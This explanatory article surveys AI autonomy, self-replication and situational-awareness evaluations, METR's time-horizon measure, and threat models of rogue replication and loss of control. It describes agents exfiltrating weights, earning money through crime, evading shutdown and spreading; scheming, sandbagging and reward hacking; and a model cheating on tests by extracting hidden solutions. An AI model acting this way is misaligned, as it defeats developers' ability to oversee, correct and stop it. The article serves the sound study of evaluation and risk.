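# Autonomy evaluations for AI agents, and how they relate to self-replication and situational awareness tests

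## What autonomy, self-replication and situational awareness tests measure

Autonomy evaluations test how much an AI system can do over a long task without human help. AI companies, government institutes and independent research groups run them on new models, often alongside two related kinds of tests. Self-replication tests measure whether a system can obtain computers and set up working copies of itself on them. Situational awareness tests measure what a model knows about itself and its circumstances, including whether it can tell a test from real use.

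Interest in all three comes largely from concern about loss of control, a state in which developers can no longer reliably steer or stop an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review that governments initiated after a 2023 summit, lists autonomous action, replication and situational awareness among the capabilities that could contribute to it. It is less clear how well test scores indicate this risk, since a system may do well because the test was easy, or badly because the testers gave it poor tools.

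### Agents and scaffolds

A language model only produces text. To act, it needs a program, called a scaffold, that reads the text, carries out the action the text specifies and returns the result. A model running in a loop with a scaffold is called an agent. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) describes this loop. The scaffold sends the model a prompt with a goal, such as "Set up a Bitcoin wallet", and a list of available actions. The model may write out some reasoning before it writes its next action, such as running a command, opening a web page or giving a subtask to a second instance of the model. The scaffold executes the action on a virtual machine (a computer simulated in software), adds the action and its outcome to the prompt, and sends the prompt back to the model. The loop repeats until the agent returns an answer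 or gets stuck.

At each step, the model has only its instructions and the record of what has happened so far. The simplest scaffold in the 2023 study dropped the earliest actions from that record when it grew longer than the model could read at once. An agent that has lost the record of its first steps may fail for reasons that have little to do with the model, so a score reflects the model and the scaffold together.

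### Running and scoring a test

Kinniment and colleagues define a task as having four parts: instructions for the agent, directions for preparing its machine and accounts, directions for a human overseer, and grading criteria. The overseer steps in when an action would reach the outside world. For example, if an agent emailed a stranger, the overseer would intercept the email and play the recipient. A human then marked the run as complete, partially complete or not complete. The criteria could be generous. On a task to list the ten most-read BBC articles of the day, any correct titles from the homepage earned a "partially complete".

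METR (2024), a non-profit that specialises in testing AI agents, later published an example protocol with rules on how much an agent may spend and how often to repeat tasks. An agent uses computing power for every token, a word or fragment of a word, that it reads or writes. METR recommends a budget of at least twice what it would cost to pay a person for the same task. Tasks need repeating because the same agent with the same prompt can succeed once and fail the next time, even when the model's word choice is not randomised. A developer who wants to claim with 95% confidence that a model is below some level of concern should repeat the tasks until the whole confidence interval is below that level, or else treat the model as above it.

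METR also wants someone to read the transcripts of failed runs, since a bug in the task can lower a score just as incompetence does. Cheating inflates scores. METR's (2026) measurement of GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model, depended heavily on how the testers detected and counted cheating.

METR's 2024 protocol combines an agent's results on many tasks into a single number of hours. It sorts tasks into levels by how long they take a person, with each level covering tasks four times as long as those in the level below. Level 0 holds tasks of 1 to 4 minutes and level 6 holds tasks of 64 to 256 hours. The evaluator averages the success rates within each level, adds the averages to get a total L, and converts it to hours with the formula H = 4^L / 60. If an agent always succeeds at level 0, succeeds 94%, 80%, 50% and 10% of the time at levels 1 to 4, and never succeeds above that, its L is 3.34 and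 its H is about 1.7 hours.

This was an early form of what METR now calls the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human takes, that an agent completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. The time horizon depends heavily on the success rate chosen. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*, METR estimated Opus 4.5's time horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate and 27 minutes for 80%.

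These results all depend on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's best performance. They can rewrite the prompt, improve the scaffold, add tools or train the model further. METR has them do this on separate practice tasks so that they do not fit the agent to the test. It considers elicitation sufficient if another team could not "rapidly and predictably" improve the result. Few published results include evidence on whether they meet this criterion. Without a description of the elicitation, a claim about what a model can do is, as *Frontier Lag* (2026) puts it, a claim about a testing configuration. The same paper cites Apollo Research, another testing organisation, which observed that models that fail without tools or scaffolding often succeed with them.

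### One example from each family

An autonomy evaluation measures how long or complex a task an agent can complete without help. One of the harder example tasks in METR's protocol is to find possible duplicate transactions in payment data, converting currencies at historical rates and handling every time-zone case correctly. The task would take a person between 16 and 64 hours and involves nothing dangerous. METR acknowledges in its guide to these evaluations that its tasks are not closely tied to particular threat models (detailed accounts of how a system could cause harm). It says they measure something more like a general ability to do engineering and research at a professional level.

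A self-replication test checks whether an agent can set up a working copy of itself, or of a stand-in model, on another machine. In a simple version, testers give the agent a language model's files and a login for an empty server, then send the server a question to see whether a model answers. A component test covers one step of the process, such as renting the server. An end-to-end test requires the agent to complete every step in one run.

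Researchers disagree about where autonomous replication begins. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) includes exfiltration, in which the system copies its own weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) out of its developer's control. *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) likewise includes breaking out of the local environment under "self-proliferation". Kinniment and colleagues deliberately left out escape because someone might already have leaked or stolen the weights. An agent could therefore meet their definition without being able to leave its developer's servers.

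Situational awareness is a model's ability to know facts about itself and its circumstances and to act on them. In a simple test, researchers show a model a conversation and ask whether it comes from an evaluation or from ordinary use. The ability to recognise a test is called evaluation awareness. *AI Awareness* (2025), a survey of the field, finds that current studies concentrate on whether models can tell training, evaluation and deployment apart, notice risks in their surroundings, and adapt their behaviour accordingly.

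Situational awareness requires more than general knowledge about AI. *Taken out of context* (2023) illustrates this with an example from philosophy, in which Brad Pitt, not knowing who he is, reads a newspaper story about the actor Brad Pitt. He learns facts about Brad Pitt, but not that he is the man in the story. Similarly, a model may contain plenty of information about how companies test models of its type without applying any of it to itself. "Awareness" here implies nothing about consciousness. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) treats situational awareness as a skill that researchers can test through behaviour, and warns against confusing it with awareness as philosophers and psychologists use the term.

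### A common origin, and a server

Long autonomous tasks and replication started out in one research programme. Kinniment and colleagues worked at ARC Evals, a team inside the Alignment Research Center, and they gave the name autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA, to a cluster of four abilities. A system is capable of ARA to the extent that it can, without help,

- earn an income, whether by freelancing or by online crime;
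- turn that income, or whatever else it has, into extra computing power;
- get its weights and scaffold running on other machines, and upgrade itself;
- notice that a plan is not working and switch to a different one.

ARC Evals regarded autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) as a threshold beyond which it might become much harder to bound what a system could do. Its pilot suite had twelve tasks, a mix of replication steps and general errands, and the agents of the time completed only the easiest ones. ARC Evals announced in September 2023 that it would leave its parent organisation, and it was renamed METR that December, according to METR's own chronology.

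Later work increasingly separated the two subjects. Shevlane and colleagues had already listed long-horizon planning, self-proliferation and situational awareness as three separate dangerous capabilities in May 2023. METR's 2024 protocol covered autonomous work in general and treated the acquisition of computing power as one threat among several. This was probably partly for practical reasons. METR wanted a continuous, evenly spaced measure so that developers could make forecasts and see how much margin they had left. A demanding threshold like autonomous replication and adaptation (ARA) cannot provide such a measure, because an agent that has mastered three of the four required abilities still falls short.

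The families of tests overlap, though, as one of the 2023 tasks shows. The testers gave an agent an account with Amazon's cloud service and told it to install GPT-J, an open-source language model, on a rented server and confirm that it produced text. This is routine engineering work that involves configuring the machine, installing the software and writing a little code. It is also a step of replication, since a system that wants to run elsewhere has to get a model working on a new machine. If the model were the agent's own, the task would also require situational awareness, because the agent would need to know which model it is, where its files are and what hardware it runs on. Uuk and colleagues say more generally that replication requires a model to access and apply knowledge of itself.

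The actual task required much less. GPT-J was a stand-in, so the agent needed no knowledge of itself, and the testers supplied the account, so the agent did not have to find a way to pay. Success would have shown that the agent could competently administer a server and carry out one component of replication.

### Can do and tends to do

Researchers distinguish a system's capability, what it can do if it tries, from its propensity, what it tends to do without being told to. Shevlane and colleagues divide evaluations the same way, into those that test for dangerous capabilities and those that test a model's inclination to use them harmfully.

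Autonomy evaluations almost entirely measure capability. Testers give the agent a goal and see how far it gets. Most self-replication tests also measure capability, because the instructions tell the agent to make the copy. In the 2023 study, when an agent refused a task on ethical grounds, the overseers replaced the refusal so that the run could continue, since they wanted to measure ability and not inclination. Such a result doesn't show whether the model would have copied anything without being told to. To test that, researchers need a setting in which copying is possible and nobody has requested it.

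Situational awareness is harder to classify as a capability or a propensity. Asking a model which company trained it measures capability. Whether the model uses such knowledge without a reminder is closer to a propensity, and *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* names this unprompted use as its main concern. Unprompted use can also make other tests less reliable. A model that recognises an evaluation might underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging, and its low autonomy score would then understate its ability.

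According to Bengio and colleagues, loss of control requires three conditions: an AI system has sufficient capabilities, it has a propensity to use them against human control, and its deployment gives it the access and opportunity to do harm. Perfect scores on autonomy, self-replication and situational awareness tests would demonstrate at most the first two conditions, and on most existing tests only the first.

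### From a score to a conclusion

Support for even the narrower claim depends on the score's validity, which Uuk and colleagues divide into three kinds. Construct validity is how well a test measures the property researchers want to measure. A model that correctly names its developer, for instance, may be repeating memorised text. Content validity is how fully a test covers the relevant parts of that property. The GPT-J task, which provides a ready-made account, covers only part of replication. External validity is how well a result holds outside the test setting, where an agent may meet unclear instructions, identity checks and people trying to stop it.

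If the agent did not cheat, a high score at least shows that one agent completed those tasks under those conditions, whereas a low score may only mean that the testers did not find the right scaffold. Kinniment and colleagues said that their results do not set an upper bound on the risk from the models they tested, and *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) states that current tests in general cannot yet rule out a given harmful capability.

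In 2024, METR thought a substantial risk of catastrophe (more than 0.1%) was unlikely if a developer followed the protocol and measured a horizon below one hour, even after a further fourfold scale-up of the model. It had no rule for higher scores that it felt able to defend. Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of nearly five hours, though METR calculated it somewhat differently, is well above one hour, so that inference does not cover it. Evidence is therefore still needed to establish what high or low scores in each of the three families of tests show about danger, and the answer may differ among them.

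## Threat models that link these abilities to loss of control

A test score can indicate danger only when paired with an account of how a capable system would cause harm. Two such accounts have most influenced replication testing. Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at ARC Evals, drafted one in 2023, and METR published the other in November 2024. Theorists separately developed accounts of situational awareness, which mostly concern what could go wrong before any copy of the system leaves its developer.

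### Wijk's threshold

ARC Evals had judged the agents of 2023 low-risk because they failed too many simple tasks. Wijk instead asked how capable an agent would have to be before its autonomy justified serious concern. He imagined an agent in an unmonitored data centre with a virtual machine, internet access, its own weights and scaffold, and a modest sum of money. The agent meets his threshold for ARA if it can pay for and create replicas of itself, each with roughly the same starting resources, and become plausibly resilient to people trying to shut it down.

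Past that threshold, an agent that captured a small share of the income from cybercrime or outsourced work might control billions of dollars. Kinniment and colleagues add that copies could spend their money on running faster, fine-tuning themselves or possibly training more advanced successors, and could improve at a specific task, such as designing bioweapons.

No laboratory can check whether an agent would make a fortune or stay hidden for years. Wijk therefore made four assumptions that reduce what an agent has to demonstrate. If it can go from one copy to a few, evaluators assume it could go on to many. It only has to be plausibly resistant to shutdown, which he took to mean that the agent is either hard to detect or able to get computing power in several different ways. It has to cope with the kind of changes a year might bring, such as a website closing, but not with biometric identity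 checks across the whole internet. Where a realistic test would be unsafe or illegal, evaluators assume that circumstances favour the agent.

These assumptions are conservative because they make it more likely that the alarm is raised too early than too late. An agent that fails under them would probably fail outside the laboratory too, but one that passes might still run into an obstacle that the test left out.

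Wijk also sketched tasks at different levels of difficulty. Nearly any agent above the threshold should manage the easiest tasks, such as installing GPT-J or repairing a broken software installation. The borderline tasks included building a booking website for which a client would pay about $2,000, and getting a model with 30 billion parameters to run across eight GPUs. He suggested that developers pick a set of borderline tasks and make sure that no agent built on their models succeeds at more than some fraction of them, such as half. He set the limit as a fraction because an agent that lacks one of these skills might find a way around it. Wijk presented this as a rough personal attempt, not as the position of ARC Evals.

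### METR's rogue replication model

Unlike Wijk's threshold, which describes an agent, METR's 2024 threat model describes a sequence of events in which a model's weights get out of its developer's control and agents running on them acquire revenue and computing power, evade shutdown, and grow in number.

People can leak, steal or publish a model's weights without any help from the model. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026) therefore distinguishes agents that people launch on purpose from agents that spread on their own initiative. Someone who launches a freely downloadable model doesn't have to get past a developer's security, but a rogue frontier system would have to copy its weights out or find a substitute for them. It would also need some tendency to do this, and Air and colleagues note that the UK's AI Security Institute, a government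 body that tests models, had reported no spontaneous attempts in its evaluations.

Once outside, a copy has running costs. Air and colleagues put the rent for one A100, a data-centre GPU sufficient for their smaller models, at $1 to $2 an hour, and for two of the newer H100s at $5 to $8. A copy on the cheaper hardware would have to earn $24 to $48 a day to keep running, and more to pay for a second copy. An agent that took over other people's machines would avoid the rent, but the owners might notice.

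Copies of an agent are difficult to shut down when they run on machines with many different owners. According to *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), a framework for organisations that deploy agents, no party then has the authority to stop all the copies. An organisation can limit in advance how many agents it runs and how much they spend, but the framework places rogue replication at the limit of what these measures can address.

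The agents could also change as their population grows. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that copies which earn more or hide better would displace the rest, until the population consisted of systems suited to survival and spread, and it describes a possible "point of no return" for human oversight. This would require adaptation as well as replication, because selection works on inherited differences and exact copies of a model have none. The agents would have to alter their weights, instructions or scaffolds and pass the changes on. Even then, selection among copies would likely be slow compared with deliberate engineering at AI companies.

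### What failure at one step rules out

If every step in such a sequence is necessary, an agent that cannot do one of them cannot complete the sequence. Tests of individual steps are therefore useful for ruling out danger. Success at several steps is much weaker evidence that the agent can complete the sequence, because it may still fail at a remaining step.

Two models with the same average score can have different chances of completing a chain of steps. Suppose two models both average 72.5% over four steps. Model A succeeds 72.5% of the time at each step, while Model B succeeds 95% of the time at three steps and 5% of the time at the last. If the steps are independent, the chance of completing the chain is the product of the four rates. For Model A this is 0.725⁴, or about 28%, and for Model B it is 0.95³ × 0.05, or about 4%.

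Retries raise an agent's chance of completing a step. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Average over the four steps | 72.5% | 72.5% |
| Whole chain, one try per step | 28% | 4% |
| Whole chain, up to 5 tries per step | 99% | 23% |
| Whole chain, up to 20 tries per step | nearly 100% | 64% |

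A 5% success rate is therefore little reassurance if the agent can easily keep trying. But the formula holds only if the agent notices each failure and no failure does lasting damage. In practice, a failed attempt might use up the money or alert someone.

It also matters why the agent fails. A 5% success rate could mean that the agent has a one-in-twenty chance on every try, or that it always succeeds with one cloud provider in twenty and never with the others. In the second case, retrying the same provider doesn't help, and Model B's chance of completing the chain stays at about 4%. Its chance rises if it tries other providers. Reporting only the 5% doesn't distinguish between these cases.

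The independence of the steps is also an assumption. Model A completes the chain 72.5% of the time if its failures all fall in the same runs, but it might never complete the chain if they are spread over different runs. Model B cannot exceed 5% in either case, because a single pass through the chain can't succeed more often than its weakest step.

Air and colleagues found a bottleneck of this kind. Claude Opus 4.5 started the software that serves the copied model in 26 of 37 runs, but the copy answered questions in only 6. Its successor, which Anthropic released about three months later, failed at that point in far fewer runs, so a safety argument that depends on models failing at one step can quickly become outdated.

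Failure at one step rules out replication only if that step is necessary. In February 2026, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* gave identity checks at cloud providers as an example of a key step that models could not reliably pass. Failing these checks stops an agent from renting machines, but the agents that Air and colleagues tested had to break into their target machines, so they faced no such check. To rule out replication, an evaluator has to show that an agent fails on every route it could take. If three independent routes each work 5% of the time, the chance that at least one works is about 14%.

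### Why one copy is not spread

An agent that completes the chain has made one new copy. Whether a population grows depends on how many copies each copy makes before someone shuts it down:

new copies per copy = attempts per day × success rate × days survived

The population grows only if the product of attempts per day, success rate and days survived is above 1, just as an infection spreads only if each case causes more than one further case. Suppose one agent makes one attempt a day, succeeds 81% of the time and survives for one day, which gives 1 × 0.81 × 1 = 0.81. Another succeeds only 6% of the time but makes ten attempts a day and survives for three days, which gives 10 × 0.06 × 3 = 1.8. Air and colleagues measured these success rates in the laboratory for Claude Opus 4.6 (81%) and Opus 4 (6%), but the other values are made up, so the comparison is not evidence about those models.

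After ten generations, a hundred copies of the more reliable agent would dwindle to about 12, while a hundred copies of the less reliable one would grow to about 36,000. A population that starts from a single copy is more likely to die out. If each copy makes exactly 30 attempts, each with an independent 6% chance of success, the first copy leaves no successor about 16% of the time, and its line eventually dies out in roughly a quarter of cases.

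Defenders can reduce any of the three factors. In the second example, shutting copies down within 40 hours instead of three days would stop the growth, even if the agents remained just as good at copying themselves.

Very little evidence exists on what these values would be outside a laboratory. Each replication took 30 to 60 minutes in the experiments by Air and colleagues, who also cite a median of ten days before companies detect an intrusion. Together, those figures would suggest explosive growth if targets were as easy to find as in the experiments, where the experimenters told the agent where to find its next target and gave that target suitable GPUs. Air and colleagues think finding exploitable machines with enough GPU capacity would probably be the main bottleneck outside the laboratory. Attempts per day could then be far lower than the copying speed allows, and they would fall further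 as the easy targets ran out.

### Would a rogue population last?

One objection to the rogue replication model is that people could do the same harm with the same weights. A criminal group with bank accounts and human members could run thousands of copies of a model to commit fraud. This requires less of the model, so it will probably happen earlier. Human-run agents would also compete with rogue copies for income. If they drove the price of AI services down to little more than the cost of computing power, a rogue copy that also had to pay for concealment would struggle to break even.

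The usual reply concerns control more than the amount of harm. Police can arrest the people who run a criminal operation, or threaten them with prison. With a population of agents that has no owner, there is nobody to arrest or threaten, and the agents may keep running after whoever launched them has lost interest. The objection seems right about near-term fraud, where autonomy adds fairly little, but it is less convincing about a population of agents that nobody controls.

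Researchers also disagree about how well defenders would respond. Rogue agents would operate on the fringes of society and would have to evade people looking for them. The larger their operations grew, the more traces they would leave. AI companies would have far more computing power and probably better models, which defenders could use to find and repair weaknesses before the rogue agents exploited them.

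Those who take the threat more seriously doubt that society would use this advantage in time. Many organisations are slow to fix known faults in their systems, and an international response would need many governments to cooperate. Agents that did little visible damage might not provoke a response at all. Defenders would also have to learn what to look for. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how to detect loss of control from public information, treats an uncontrolled agent as a fundamentally new category of threat actor. Even so, some who defend the threat model claim only that roughly human-level agents could be hard to eliminate, and accept that governments could keep such agents off most of the world's GPUs.

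The two sides also disagree about how a slowdown in AI development would affect the threat. Sceptics argue that governments able to restrain the leading companies could restrain rogue agents just as easily. The other side replies that companies are easy to find because they have offices and employees, while a rogue population would have neither and might keep improving during a pause. The danger from even a weak population therefore depends partly on how long the leading developers pause.

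A copy of a model also needs hardware to run on. A frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, but Barnett (2026), in *The Closing Window*, points out that a cluster of only a few can run it. He puts the weights of the largest open models at about a terabyte. At one gigabit per second, a copy of that size takes a little over two hours to transfer, so moving it is not a serious barrier. Running it is harder, because the weights alone would not fit in the 640 gigabytes of GPU memory on a server with eight 80-gigabyte GPUs.

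Smaller models run on much cheaper equipment, so the rogue agents best able to earn money and avoid detection are likely to have the fewest machines they can run on. Air and colleagues expect this constraint to loosen as small models improve, and suggest that a capable agent might switch to a smaller model or train one to imitate itself. Whether a small model would be good enough depends on the defences it meets, which may also improve.

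### Whether catastrophe requires replication

Replication is central to the main threat models. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) compares the threat models of METR, OpenAI and Google DeepMind and finds replication among the core abilities in each, along with others such as acquiring resources and self-improvement. This does not mean that replication is necessary for a catastrophe.

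An agent working inside an AI company could do harm without copying itself anywhere, because it already runs on the company's computers and may have permission to edit code, start experiments or help train the next model. *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, an essay on how developers could argue that their systems are safe, sorts catastrophes by whether they involve a rogue deployment, in which a model runs outside its developer's safety measures. Sabotage by a model doing its assigned job would not count as a rogue deployment.

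A rogue deployment could also be internal, with an agent starting unauthorised copies of itself on its developer's own machines. METR assesses this possibility in its Frontier Risk Report. Wiblin, a podcast host who has discussed the report, suggests that an agent might do this even without a drive to survive, because developers train models to pursue tasks aggressively by whatever means they find, and extra computing power often helps.

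Some accounts of loss of control involve no resistance from the system. Uuk and colleagues distinguish active loss of control, in which a system works against human oversight, from passive loss of control, in which people hand over more and more decisions until they can no longer follow or reverse them. Their review covers only the active kind. They assess replication as one of eight relevant properties but do not model how the eight combine.

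The *International AI Safety Report 2026* makes a more limited claim, that loss of control would require some ability to keep operating despite attempts at shutdown. It gives replication as one example of such an ability, not as a requirement in itself. Another example is the ability to deter or prevent people from regaining control.

AI agents would have to replicate to form a self-sustaining population outside anyone's control, but loss of control can also happen without replication. A model that fails a sound replication test may still be dangerous in a job with wide access and little supervision.

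Some researchers defend ARA tests on different grounds, as a proxy for more dangerous abilities. An agent that cannot rent a server, pay for it and recover from a few errors is unlikely to be able to subvert a company or a government. Passing is less informative, because buying computing power and installing a model takes roughly the skill of a decent software engineer, well below the expert hacking that many catastrophe scenarios assume.

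### The role of situational awareness

An agent that spreads needs situational awareness to install itself. In scenarios without an escape, the same ability would let a model with unwanted goals behave well for as long as its developer could still correct it.

Ajeya Cotra's *Without Specific Countermeasures, the Easiest Path to Transformative AI Likely Leads to AI Takeover* (2022) describes a company that trains a model on human ratings of its work. As the model comes to understand the training process and its raters, it can get high ratings by telling them what they want to hear, even when honest work would score lower. The company sees good results and deploys many copies. Eventually the copies have enough influence that humans can no longer correct them, and good behaviour stops being the best way for them to achieve their goals. The model doesn't need to self-replicate in this scenario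 because the company makes the copies.

Ngo and colleagues, in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, focus on errors in the reward, the signal used to score a model's behaviour during training. Any model may learn to exploit these errors, but a situationally aware model could also work out which exploits its supervisors would notice and use only the others. Penalising visible misbehaviour may then teach the model to be more selective about which errors it exploits, instead of more honest.

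Joe Carlsmith's *Scheming AIs* (2023) treats situational awareness as a prerequisite for scheming. Carlsmith uses "schemer" to mean a model that performs well in training because doing so will help it or other AIs gain power later. Such a model must understand that it is in training, care about something beyond the current training episode, and perform well as part of a plan to gain power. A model with situational awareness might have no such goals, and a useful assistant needs much of the same knowledge to do its job.

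Failing a situational awareness test can therefore help rule out scheming, as failing a replication test can help rule out self-replication. But a model aware enough to scheme may also be sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming, on tests of its awareness, so failure is reassuring only if evaluators have good reason to think the model was trying.

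## Timed task suites and the time horizon

In most of the threat models above, an agent has to carry out a long series of steps without help. METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of that ability. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group quoted in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, has called METR's benchmark the best one available for extrapolating to very capable AI systems. But the benchmark consists mostly of ordinary software work, so linking its results to danger requires a separate argument.

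### From human times to a horizon

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the method. The original suite had 170 tasks, including 66 very short ones, some taking a person about a second. The others came from RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems, and HCAST, a larger collection of tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, training a classifier (a program that sorts data into categories) takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours. METR designs the tasks so that a newcomer can do them from the instructions and a program can check the result.

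To find out how long a task takes, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt it as quickly as they can. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts' times, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. When it has no reliable times, it uses an expert's estimate or the time someone needed while checking the task for faults.

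The human times may be wrong in either direction. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that they probably overestimate how long an expert would need, because the contractors have never seen the project, whereas professionals usually work on code they know. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to what a new hire or a freelancer could do in two hours. Leaving out failed attempts could make the times for the hardest tasks too short, since the people who gave up might have needed longer than those who finished.

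After elicitation, METR runs the agent six times on every task in the main suite, with limits on time and tokens. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* reports about eight runs per task for earlier models. Software and human reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and the human reviewers decide how to rescore them.

Finally, METR fits a logistic curve to the results. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near 100% success on very short tasks to near 0% on very long ones. It can be written as

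log-odds of success = β × log₂(H / t)

where t is the human time for the task, H is the 50% time horizon and β is the slope. The log-odds are the natural logarithm of the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. They are 0 at a 50% chance of success and about 1.39 at 80%. Each doubling of the task length lowers them by β. METR finds the 50% and 80% horizons by reading off the task lengths at which the curve passes through those success rates.

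The horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an agent can keep running. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so an agent with a two-hour horizon may finish a two-hour task in much less time. The 50% success rate is an average across tasks, and an agent's chance of success can vary widely from one task to another. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

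### How reliable is a five-hour agent?

The Decoder reported that Claude Opus 4.5's time horizons on the original suite were 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and 27 minutes at 80%. These horizons are log₂(289/27), or about 3.42, doublings apart, and the log-odds of success differ by 1.39 between them. The log-odds therefore fall by 1.39 / 3.42, or about 0.4, each time task length doubles. With this slope, the formula predicts the model's success rate on a task of any length.

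| Time the task takes a person | Predicted success of Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 99% |
| 2 minutes | 95% |
| 27 minutes | 80% |
| 4 hours 49 minutes | 50% |
| 16 hours | 33% |
| 40 hours | 22% |

The values at both ends are extrapolations from the fit, not measurements. The original suite had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more for checking predictions about long tasks. At the short end, the curve doesn't establish that Opus 4.5 fails one in a hundred trivial tasks. METR declines to report a 99% horizon because it would need many more very short tasks, and because a few faulty tasks could distort the result. In a suite of 170 tasks, two broken ones would keep a perfect agent below 99%.

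The shallow slope shows that task length is only a rough guide to difficulty. Increasing the length more than tenfold, from 27 minutes to almost five hours, lowers the predicted success rate only from 80% to 50%. Presumably some long tasks are tedious but easy, and some short ones require an insight the agent lacks.

Because the slope is so shallow, small changes in success rate also have large effects on the horizon. If Opus 4.5 had succeeded on 55% of five-hour tasks instead of 50%, and the rest of the curve had moved with it, its horizon would have been about 40% longer, or nearly seven hours. *How to game the METR plot* objects on this basis, arguing that the logistic form largely guarantees the exponential trend and that accuracy on HCAST alone is enough to predict it.

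With a fixed slope, steady gains in a model's log-odds of success produce exponential growth in its time horizon. But the horizon is based on how long people took to complete the tasks, and a model with a longer horizon does succeed on tasks that took people longer. The growth curve exaggerates progress mainly when a model's score depends on a few long tasks, which it might solve by luck or because its training included similar ones.

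### Growth since GPT-4

In January 2026, METR (2026) replaced the original suite with Time Horizon 1.1, which has 228 tasks, and re-estimated the horizons of 14 models. The first five rows below come from that release, and the last two are later measurements on the same suite.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
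| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | at least 16 hours | beyond the reliable range |

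In March, METR (2026) corrected a mistake in its regularisation, a technique that keeps a fitted curve from following noise too closely. The correction lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. Opus 4.5's January figure of 320 minutes could fall to as little as 256. An error of this size matters little when measuring a two-hundredfold growth in horizons, but it is larger than some of the gaps between competing models.

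How fast the horizon grows depends on the period and the task suite. METR's January release gives a doubling time of 196 days since 2019. Since 2023, the doubling time is 165 days on the original suite and 131 on the new one. Since 2024, it is 109 and 89 days, respectively. Over a year, the horizon would grow about 3.6-fold if it doubled every 196 days and about 17-fold if it doubled every 89 days.

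Part of the apparent acceleration comes from the choice of tasks. On the new suite, the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%, which made the line between them steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different distribution of difficulty. All these doubling times also predate the March correction, which lowered the newest models' estimates most and so would lengthen the recent doubling times somewhat.

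Even so, progress in early 2026 surprised some people who followed the trend closely. In January, Cotra forecast that the longest horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year. A few weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already at about 12 hours. Cotra, who now works at METR, doesn't take the 12-hour figure literally, but in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026) she concluded that her forecasts for software engineering were much too conservative.

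In another METR update, published in November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) evaluated public models for abilities that could speed up AI research. The new suite has longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of an MIT Technology Review article. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites a report by The Information that recent models such as GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. The Newsroom America and Faisal accounts are second-hand, but they agree that the exponential trend has continued.

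### Why the suite reached its ceiling

METR fits a logistic curve to estimate the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time, so the results must include enough failures to show the success rate falling as tasks get longer. If an agent solves most of the longest tasks, its results give little information about where that fall would come, and several very different curves fit them almost equally well.

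Time Horizon 1.1 has 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, but METR measured human times for only five of them, and the rest have estimated times. According to The Decoder, only five tasks in the suite are 16 hours or longer, so one more success raises the success rate in that range by 20 percentage points. Repeating the same tasks helps less than adding new ones because an agent often gets the same result each time.

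The resulting interval for Opus 4.6 runs from about 5 to 66 hours. In Lee (2026), *Why it’s getting harder to measure AI performance*, METR's David Rein stresses that his organisation means it literally when it calls the measurement "extremely noisy". Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be real or a statistical artefact. When METR added Mythos Preview to its chart in May, it attached a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with this suite.

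Cheating caused an even larger problem with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released later. In METR's evaluation, the model exploited faults in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions, and it had the highest rate of cheating of any public model METR had tested. A model that cheats can pass the automatic check without doing the task. Evaluators who count such runs as failures may mark a model down on tasks it could have solved honestly, but counting them as successes credits it with work it didn't do.

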